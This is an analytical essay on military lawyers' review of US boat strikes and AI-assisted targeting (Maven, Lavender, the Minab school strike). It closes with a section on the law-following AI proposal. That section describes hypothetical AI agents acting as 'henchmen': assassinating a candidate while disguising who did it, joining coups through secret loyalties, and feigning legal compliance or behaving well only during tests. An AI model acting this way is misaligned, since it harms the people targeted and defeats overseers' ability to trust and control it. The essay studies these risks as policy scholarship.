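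A lawyer might also argue that the wreck and its cargo were the target and that the harm to the men was incidental. This argument relies on the Justice Department's theory about drug revenue, and the attacker would still have to take feasible precautions. The hull was upside down in the water and an aircraft was watching it. It is not publicly known whether a ship could have reached the men, but nothing reported suggests that the wreck had to be destroyed within the hour.

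Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2025) that Bradley did not regard the attack as a "double tap". The term usually refers to a follow-up strike on rescuers and has no legal meaning, so it does not matter much whether the term fits this attack.

The adviser on 2 September worked under far better conditions than lawyers in most fast strikes. She was beside the commander and had most of an hour to think, and no American troops were under fire. If her advice was wrong, more time or closer access would probably not have corrected it.

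American forces treated later survivors differently. After a strike on 16 October 2025, they rescued two men and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. After several strikes on 27 October, they alerted the Mexican navy to a survivor, whom searchers never found. One official told The Intercept that the change in treatment proved the military knew the September killings were wrong. It may also mean that the military changed its orders or wanted to avoid another controversy.

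### Seventy-three disclosed strikes

By 4 December 2025, the day of Bradley's briefings, the United States had carried out 22 strikes and killed at least 87 people, according to Lawfare. Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026, as Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports. On 30 November 2026 a strike in the Caribbean killed six more people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes it as the 73rd disclosed attack. There is no official death toll, and the article cites counts of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from UPI.

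Southern Command usually announces a strike with a short video and a statement that intelligence confirmed the boat's role in trafficking. It did not identify the six people killed on 30 November or publish evidence against them. Saul considers the strikes unlawful and says they may plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued the government in Massachusetts. In November 2026 Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first lawsuit by survivors. They allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March and severely burned two of the 17 crew, hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat and found no contraband. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the error was factual, and a lawyer relying on the task force's own intelligence would have been unlikely to catch it.

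The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its own targeting process. According to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*, the evaluation will not cover whether the strikes are legal. Common Dreams' *Asking the Right Questions* reports that civil liberties groups sued in December 2025 for the release of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. The government still refused to publish even a redacted version in 2026.

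CBS News also confirmed with several officials that the aircraft used in the first attack was painted to look like a civilian plane. The law of armed conflict forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, a violation called perfidy. The paint may have had another purpose, but a government that claims to be at war must follow this rule.

### Does a lawyer's approval excuse the commander?

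An official at Special Operations Command said that Bradley was "happy to take responsibility" for his decisions on 2 September. Whether a court would hold him responsible depends partly on how far legal advice protects a commander.

Under Yoram Dinstein's rule, relying on a lawyer's advice in good faith protects a commander unless the advice was manifestly wrong. The rule is sensible because commanders are not lawyers, and they will be more willing to ask for advice if following it gives them some protection. Without the exception for manifestly wrong advice, a compliant lawyer's approval could protect a commander no matter what the crime.

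American military law gives less protection to commanders who rely on legal advice. According to the official discussion in the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, relying on a lawyer's advice is not in itself a defence, although relying on a pronouncement by the responsible official or agency may be. An opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel is therefore a stronger basis for a defence than the spoken advice of a staff lawyer. A lawyer's advice can still be evidence that the commander was honest about the facts, and it may reduce the sentence.

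Bradley could defend his part in the first strike by saying he had deferred to the government's highest legal authority on whether the country was at war, since a commander in the field can hardly be expected to overrule the Justice Department on that question. But officials told The Intercept that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel did not sign the opinion until days after the strike on 2 September. Bradley may have known what it would conclude, but relying on a draft is harder to defend than relying on a finished opinion.

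For the second strike, Bradley would have to rely mainly on Hamaguchi's advice, because nothing reported about the opinion suggests that it permits attacks on shipwrecked people. Her advice would give him little protection. If she told him he could attack two helpless men, she contradicted the Defense Department's own manual. The *Law of War Manual* discusses when a subordinate must refuse an order, and its example is that "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". Her advice would then be manifestly wrong, and an admiral could be expected to notice. If she said he could strike only if the men were still fighting, her advice was correct, and any mistake lay in how Bradley read the video.

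Whether the lawyer could be convicted as an accomplice depends mainly on intent. An accomplice ordinarily has to intend to help with the crime, so an honest legal mistake would not be enough, however bad its consequences. A lawyer who knew that a strike was unlawful and approved it anyway would be at much greater risk of conviction. To distinguish the two cases, a prosecutor would have to prove what the lawyer said and believed, which is hard when the advice was spoken in a secret operations centre.

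### Whom to prosecute

Daniel Maurer, a law professor and former Army judge advocate, considers the strikes murder and the orders patently unlawful. In Just Security's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026), he asks which members of the armed forces a future government should charge. (He puts the number of strikes at more than 200, but appears to have confused this with the number of deaths.) On his reading of the law, everyone from the four-star commander to the drone operator, along with the staff who planned the missions, could be guilty as a principal, an accomplice or a conspirator. That might mean hundreds or thousands of defendants.

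Maurer proposes narrowing the list of possible defendants using federal statutes that require "exemplary conduct" from commanding officers and "others in authority". These officers received the orders, planned the strikes with their staffs and passed down more specific orders. A prosecutor would start with them, then use the usual factors, such as each person's role and the available evidence, to remove names or add staff officers. A staff judge advocate advises rather than commands, so the first step would probably miss the lawyer unless a prosecutor treated her as someone "in authority". The approach follows the principle that commanders decide, but it could spare a lawyer from prosecution even if commanders had treated her approval as permission.

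Maurer thinks prosecutions are unlikely anyway. Trump could pardon everyone involved before leaving office. The Justice Department also has what Maurer calls a "golden shield" policy, which in effect protects officials who acted in line with an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, even if the office later withdraws it. A future administration could drop the policy, but it would still face accusations of taking political revenge and scapegoating soldiers. He points out that the Obama administration declined to prosecute officials over the abuse of detainees partly for fear of seeming vengeful. The Supreme Court has made charges against Trump himself unlikely, which makes the complaint about scapegoats harder to answer.

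Officials need the golden shield because they could not do their jobs if every change of government turned their approved actions into crimes. But it makes the Office of Legal Counsel very powerful. If the commander, the staff lawyer and the people below them can all cite the office's opinion for protection, the only person left to blame is its author, who will say that he gave his honest view of the law and that somebody else decided to use it.

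In *Command and Consequence*, Russell (2026) argues that officers who authorise or carry out unlawful orders at sea risk personal liability, and cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). A navy captain had seized a ship on instructions from the President that went further than Congress allowed, and the Court held him liable for damages despite those instructions. The case was civil, not criminal, but it shows that American courts once refused to protect an officer who had acted on an official reading of the law.

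### The 2026 review of military legal offices

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices, according to *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), a report by the Pentagon's news service. He said the offices had become "bloated" and "duplicative" over more than 20 years and had blurred lines of authority. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that each service had 45 days to decide which work belonged to its judge advocates and which to the civilian lawyers under its general counsel, then six months to carry out the changes.

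A memo of 11 March, which Defense One (2026) obtained, suggested that the civilian offices handle business matters, acquisition, real estate, patents, medical law and some litigation, while judge advocates concentrate on combat operations, military justice and the law of armed conflict. This could free more judge advocates to advise commanders. Commanders also benefit from knowing which lawyer to ask and getting one answer.

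Hegseth wanted to judge the legal offices by whether they made the military more lethal, according to Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026). Under that standard, lawyers would get credit for removing needless restrictions but not for stopping unlawful attacks. In September 2025 Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as quoted in an ABA Journal article on the treatment of military lawyers. Sean Timmons, a critic of the review, said its purpose was to thin out the ranks and get people to retire permanently.

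West finds a contradiction between the review and the department's other decisions. In August 2025 Hegseth had authorised up to 600 judge advocates to work as temporary immigration judges. The department also lent dozens of them to federal prosecutors for cases with no military connection. In February 2026 a judge in Minnesota held one of them in contempt over the government's failures to obey court orders. The officer had never practised in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month. A department short of lawyers to advise its commanders would not ordinarily lend them out for other work.

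Having several legal offices also has some value in a system that depends on objections. In 2002 the four services commented separately on the interrogation techniques for Guantánamo, and a single office might have sent only a mild reply like the Navy's. But their objections did not prevent the approval, so the number of legal offices matters less than who has the power to ignore them all.

The review has had no clear public outcome, and the results of the 45-day assessments do not appear to have been published. On 11 May Hegseth instead convened a special panel for what he called a "comprehensive, long-term" review of the whole military legal system, in a statement reproduced in STARRS's *Secretary Hegseth announces department wide review of the military legal system* (2026). He said publicly that it was "not about tearing anything down", and Deseret News (2026) reports that he expected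 recommendations to cut bureaucracy and improve training. Under the March timetable, the services should have finished their changes around late October. But the Pentagon still called the wider review "forthcoming" in a headline of 4 November, which appears in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

### Discipline and protection for lawyers

Some defenders of the administration worry more about too many people questioning orders than about duplicated offices. In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly and other members of Congress released a video reminding service members that they need not obey illegal orders. In *Venezuela Boatstrikes Raise Legal Problems for the Entire US Military*, Marks (2025) replied that no modern chain of command can survive if each rank questions whether its orders are legal.

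He is right that a drone crew cannot investigate for itself whether the country is at war. But his argument is also a good reason to protect senior lawyers. Junior officers can reasonably trust an order if they believe a competent lawyer was free to object before it reached them. If they suspect that the secretary removes lawyers who object, they have more reason to question the order themselves.

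Congress took one small step in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to tell it why a Judge Advocate General was removed within five days after the removal. The requirement may embarrass a secretary who has no good reason, but it applies only once the lawyer has been removed, and calling the lawyer a "roadblock" would satisfy it.

West wants Congress to allow the removal of Judge Advocates General only for good cause, restore their three-star rank, and give them sole control over the careers of the lawyers below them. He also proposes a separate career track for operational law, so that lawyers who advise on strikes can specialise without harming their chances of promotion. In *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that military leaders must be able to raise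 legal concerns without fear of retaliation.

A good-cause rule would make it harder to repeat the dismissals of February 2025, although a president might challenge it as interference with his powers as commander in chief. Giving the Judge Advocate General control over military lawyers' careers would matter more to a lawyer in Hamaguchi's position, whose commander could otherwise ask for somebody more agreeable, but it would help only if the Judge Advocate General was also safe from dismissal. None of these reforms would have changed the reported outcome at Southern Command, because the Office of Legal Counsel could overrule a military lawyer even if the lawyer's job was protected.

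The midterm elections of November 2026 may give the proposals a better chance. *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* (Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, 2026) describes the result as a landslide for the Democrats and reports that, a week later, House Republicans shut down an attempt to impeach Hegseth. Trump still supported him. In September, Hegseth had told junior leaders that a tenth of the country's roughly 800 generals and admirals were no longer in the military.

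## Legal review when AI helps choose the targets: Gaza and Iran

The lawyers who advised on the boat strikes relied on intelligence that analysts had assembled. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, software did part of that work. This software, called a decision-support system, gathers data and proposes targets or options, and a human approves them. The law has not changed, but a lawyer may now have to question a conclusion that no single analyst worked out from start to finish, and there are usually many more conclusions to review.

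### How data become a target

The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and move the results between them by hand (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

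The table follows a suspected rocket store, like the warehouse on the edge of a town, through a simplified version of the process.

| Step | What happens | What a lawyer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The commander makes rocket stores a priority and decides how much evidence the staff need to identify one | Could an ordinary warehouse meet this standard? |
| Stored records | An intelligence database lists the building as a rocket store | Who last confirmed this, when, and from what? |
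| New data | Software matches the record with trucks in drone video and flags the building | Would the trucks look suspicious without the old record? |
| Nomination | Staff accept the suggestion and add the building to a ranked list | Who lives and works nearby, and is the building on a no-strike list? |
| Approval | The commander approves the strike | Has anything changed since the last image? |
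| Launch | A crew carries out the strike | Will anybody look again first? |

The question about stored records matters most because every later step depends on the answer. Trucks outside a building could serve a rocket store or a furniture business, but an officer who has already read "rocket store" will probably take them as confirmation.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* recommends similar checks. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, lists them in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). They include reviewing the reliability of the information, re-examining approved targets at reasonable intervals and getting a fresh look at the site. Analysts do most of this work, but a lawyer can withhold a favourable opinion until they have done it.

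Lawyers can also examine the software before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that reviewers must be able to foresee a system's effects. This is difficult when nobody can explain how the system got from its data to its output, and legal advisers have the same difficulty during operations.

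A system's use can also change after the review. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting. They think the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, because the main problem was how the army used them.

### Lavender and the Gospel

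The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender reportedly identifies people. The best-known allegations about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets critical of the war. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously, said that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

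By their account, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such link to an armed group. But the figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The officers said the people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers. In 2008 Israel's military lawyers argued that Gaza's police were lawful targets, and a checker who accepted that view would have found fewer errors in the same list. The rate also measures only whether the people marked belonged to a group, not who else was in the house.

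The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

The army's denial conflicts with the officers' testimony about what Lavender does. It conflicts less with their account of the checking, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. Testimony from six officers is substantial evidence of a practice, though no outsider has checked the sample or the lists. The testimony also leaves unclear whether military lawyers reviewed individual names, which nobody could do properly in 20 seconds, or only approved the method.

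### A thousand targets a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. The American military said it had struck 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to Lebanon 24's summary of an article in The Atlantic.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven during the campaign, while the company was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, cited several sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts are compatible if an officer decides which points of interest to nominate as targets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute,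 writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether an attack would be legal.

General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said that it had built a system able to attack "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". The number of lawyers who review them is not public. Assume that there are ten, and that each works a 12-hour shift and does nothing else:

- 10 lawyers × 720 minutes = 7,200 minutes of review a day
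- 7,200 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 7.2 minutes per target

Twenty lawyers would have 14.4 minutes for each target. Giving every target half an hour would take about 42 lawyers.

This is too pessimistic for targets that planners choose in advance. If the same ten lawyers received the whole list two weeks before the attack, they would have about 100 minutes per target, so finishing the list early can help as much as hiring more lawyers. But before the attack on Iran, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for settling the targets, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of a strike on a school told Bloomberg. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. When proposals arrive that quickly, the people who check them become the slowest part of the process, and commanders have a reason to hurry them.

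### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials put the death toll above 175, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters.

The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the compound. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the data the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command still labelled the building a military target, according to officials cited by The New York Times, as reported in The Jerusalem Post. An analyst had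 noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that the targeting staff used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from around 2019, when the playground was already visible. Either the image was older than reported or somebody looked at it and did not recognise a school. A newer image would have helped only if the one they used was too old to show the school.

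Nothing about the site required a quick decision. At Kunduz in 2009, the tankers might have driven away, but this school had stood in the same place for years and the United States chose the date of the attack. It is therefore hard to argue that verifying the target was not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right about the military as an institution, but a commander who received a file in which the site was confidently labeled may still have acted reasonably, depending on what else the file contained.

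Lawyers and commanders also had fewer specialists to ask. Hegseth had cut several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. These teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. Their review was never mandatory but had become routine. No team reviewed the Minab site, though the officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error. It is also unclear what any lawyer was told about the building. A lawyer with seven minutes could have asked for the date of the last image, but would probably not have found the analyst's note from 2019.

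### What part did AI play?

No public evidence shows that AI created the false label, which had been in the military's records for years. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. An essay in Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's target selection process rather than the use of AI in it.

In September, officials involved in the internal investigation put more of the blame on how people had used the software. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

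The outdated record explains how the school got onto the target list, and the evidence for it includes satellite images that anyone can buy. Reliance on Maven might explain why nobody took the school off the list, but that claim rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished investigation. Even if it is true, the staff might also have missed the error without Maven. In 1991 planners reviewed the Al Firdos bunker without such a system and did not discover that families slept there.

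After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Such a check was therefore technically possible, although it might have missed a note in an unconnected system.

AI seems to have had a more direct part in another mistake. CNN reported in September that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to wrongly believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Wattan News Agency's summary of a Newsweek analysis, the mistake was discovered only after American forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship.

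### The unpublished investigation

By late November 2026, Central Command had still not published its report on Minab. Hegseth had announced on 13 March that an investigating officer would conduct a command investigation, which Just Security describes as an administrative inquiry under an Army regulation. The officer came from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the officer submitted a first version in April and the command has held it since.

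Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. This does not answer the main objection. If walls separated the school from the base, the school was a civilian building next to a military objective, and the attackers had to treat it as civilian. In July a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the full investigation and a public version within a week. Hegseth's advisers later told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

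The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published a conclusion. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

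### More time, or more targets

Ezekannagha argues that using AI can be a feasible precaution. Software can compare a proposed target with far more records than a tired officer can, and may reveal civilians the staff would have missed. She adds that better information raises the standard of care, because commanders must make reasonable use of what is available. Lawyers could spend less time looking for basic facts and more on doubtful targets. She thinks the greatest legal risk is that a commander will accept a recommendation in which the proportionality judgement already appears settled.

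Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support systems could weaken human judgement because they are opaque and because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it enough. If a lawyer cannot find out why the software flagged a building, they can only confirm that the paperwork is complete.

Some experimental evidence suggests that automation bias depends on how much the user knows about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants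 were members of the public, not officers, and no lives were at stake. Still, the result suggests a short introductory course could leave a lawyer too trusting of AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful, such as when commanders must decide quickly. People also misread evidence without AI. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which the military mistook water jugs for explosives, the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias, according to Just Security.

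If the officials' account of Minab is right, the staff assumed that the software was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it, which is slightly different from trusting a computer's answer. British officers in Iraq made much the same mistake in 2003, when each expected somebody else to pass on the ban on hooding. A lawyer can guard against this mistake by asking for the name of the person who checked the record.

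Faster software could give lawyers more time to review strikes if commanders used the time it saves that way, but so far they have tended to order more strikes instead. Kurilla said that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan, and that data analytics and then AI allowed many more strikes, which needed more people to review them. In the Iran campaign the military used the speed to attack more targets, after the Pentagon had cut the staff who look for civilians. Just Security reports that no one in the department appears to be responsible for directing its AI spending towards legal compliance or civilian protection.

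### Questions for Congress

Hegseth's standard answer is that "humans make decisions", which is probably accurate but does not show how much those humans examined. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". The directive was also written for weapons. AI tools for planning strikes now need rules too, said Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

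Members of Congress have had trouble finding out basic facts. In March, leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate's armed services committee, said she had no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting there but needed to know for certain, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. Her remark is hard to reconcile with Kurilla's public statements. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

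Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on AI by 11 November. In their letter, they cited the school and the misidentified ship as examples of AI misuse, though the public evidence does not establish this for the school (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

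To establish what part AI played at Minab, members would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, which records it drew on, who opened the file and for how long, and what the lawyer saw. The software's logs may hold much of this, and they would be better evidence than the memories that most earlier cases depend on. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report on Minab within 30 days of its completion. In October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing", so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

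## Law-following AI and the dispute over "any lawful use"

Maven only proposes targets, but AI companies are also building agents that carry out tasks themselves, and an army could eventually give such agents orders directly. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that agents holding government power should refuse illegal orders. The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 concerned a related question, whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its model.

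### Loyal within the law

The article is about agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which did not exist when it was written. An agent is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and it would not be enough, because an intent-aligned agent would help a criminal commit crimes.

O'Keefe and his co-authors use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. It would avoid crimes likely to get its principal caught, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would weigh the risk of punishment against the benefit of the crime, so a principal who expected to escape punishment could have it break any law.

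A law-following AI also works for its principal, but the law is a side-constraint, a limit that applies whatever the goal and that the principal cannot waive. The agent refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Suppose a ministry lawfully asks an agent to find out who leaked a document. An AI henchman might break into a journalist's e-mail if it expected nobody to trace the intrusion. A law-following agent would search the ministry's own records and report that it had failed if it found nothing.

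Some customers would prefer the henchman because it would have no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and the principal might be able to erase its memory. The article therefore argues that the law should require law-following design, at least where the stakes are high.

The law is often uncertain, and an agent that stopped whenever it could imagine a legal objection would be useless. The preprint said that law-following agents should sometimes be able to take actions they judge may be illegal, while the published version is only "open to the possibility". Neither version sets a threshold. In hard cases the agent should probably consult human lawyers, but consulting them on every legal question would be too slow, so the authors expect agents or specialised "AI lawyers" to answer most questions.

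The article offered modest evidence that they could do so. On LegalBench, a test published in 2023, the model GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82 per cent of the time but recalled them correctly only 59 per cent. Later models have done much better on law school exams. However, exam questions supply the facts, and people got the facts wrong at Al Firdos, Kunduz and Minab.

### An order to kill a candidate

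The article illustrates the danger with an invented case. In 2032, President Palmer is losing her re-election campaign to Senator Stephens, and polls suggest she would do better against his running mate. AI advisers can send the president's orders directly to the armed forces, a system designed for crises in which she cannot reach the secretary of defense. She secretly uses one of these advisers to order a team of military cyber agents to assassinate Stephens. The agents study his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

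The idea comes from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts. Lawyers disagree about whether the immunity would cover such an order, but the order would be illegal either way. Carrying it out would be murder under military law and an attack on a civilian under the laws of war. A soldier who received the order would have a duty to disobey it, but in the story no soldier receives it.

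This is a legally easy case. Most of the arguments that military lawyers lost were harder because the government had a legal opinion supporting its position. A cyber agent that refused to murder a senator might still have helped sink boats in the Caribbean if its designers had trained it to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's view that the strikes were lawful.

### Why government comes first

O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure how much of the private sector needs law-following AI agents, but they are much more confident that government does. Victims of a company's agent can often sue the company, but officials and states have immunities. States also commonly pay the damages of officials who lose in court, and a president can pardon federal crimes. These gaps already weaken the threat of punishment for human officials, and an AI agent would not fear prison at all.

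In the article's example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal "person". He also could not sue the state if it had kept its immunity, or the medical staff, because the agent had deceived them. The article proposes to prevent such cases by testing agents before a government may deploy them. Congress could also declare official acts void if they were performed by an agent that had not passed.

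A government could refuse to use such agents. The authors doubt that this would last, because rival states would adopt the agents and regulators may need trusted AI to monitor private companies' AI systems.

The other argument for starting with government is that leaders need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need military personnel and civil servants. AI systems better than the top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of these people. Davidson and his co-authors think that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

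They identify three risk factors:

- an AI workforce that is loyal only to the institution's leaders
- secret loyalties, which somebody builds into a system and which are hard to detect
- exclusive access, in which a few people control AI capabilities that would help with a coup

Law-following design addresses the first of these directly, since the workforce would refuse an order to overthrow the constitution. It does much less about secret loyalties, because a system built to break the law on command would presumably pass its tests until the command came. It also does not determine who gets access to the most capable systems.

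Human refusal has been an inconsistent safeguard. According to one account of the strike on the two survivors in the Caribbean, nobody in the room dissented in the end. But a coup needs far more people to cooperate than a missile strike does, and for longer, and many of them would know it was illegal.

### Objections from Cambridge

In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the University of Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the participants' criticisms but does not claim that everyone agreed with them.

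The proposal does not specify which laws the agents must follow. The article says only that the Constitution and laws against murder matter more than laws against jaywalking, and suggests starting with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law. It also does not settle how strictly agents must follow the law. Participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that legislators sometimes pass rules without expecting strict enforcement. In war, an overly cautious weapon could endanger the soldiers relying on it by refusing to attack a lawful target.

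O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that they want a "minimally viable" policy, not perfect obedience to every law. The policy would prevent the worst outcomes, and courts and legislatures could improve it later. This answer is reasonable for traffic rules but helps less with proportionality, which the workshop report itself counts among the hardest rules to state formally.

The dispute over interpretation is more serious. Judges disagree over whether to follow a statute's literal text or its purpose, and somebody would have to choose a method for the agents. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of places at once. The article considers having it predict how a court would rule instead. The prediction would have to exclude factors such as bribery or a likely pardon, which can change the outcome of a case without making the conduct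 legal. But courts never rule on many of the legal limits on the executive branch, including some of the most important ones in war. If the agents followed the courts, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight, so the article suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random.

The president may also interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. The article leaves open whether Congress could require agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation. The proposal's value in the interrogation and boat cases depends on the answer. Agents required to accept the office's opinions would have treated Yoo's 2003 opinion as the law until the office withdrew it. If agents may reject those opinions, whoever trains and tests the agents gains some power over the elected government's view of the law.

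An agent might also only appear to comply. The article says that people need a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow the law or only producing a rationalisation, but it does not offer one. Beaver's brief on interrogation shows how hard this can be with a human lawyer. An agent might also keep to the letter of the law while searching for loopholes that legislators would have closed if they had known of them. And present training methods cannot guarantee that an agent that behaves lawfully in tests will do so afterwards. The article treats these as research problems, and argues that unreliable training is a reason to work on law-following design rather than abandon it.

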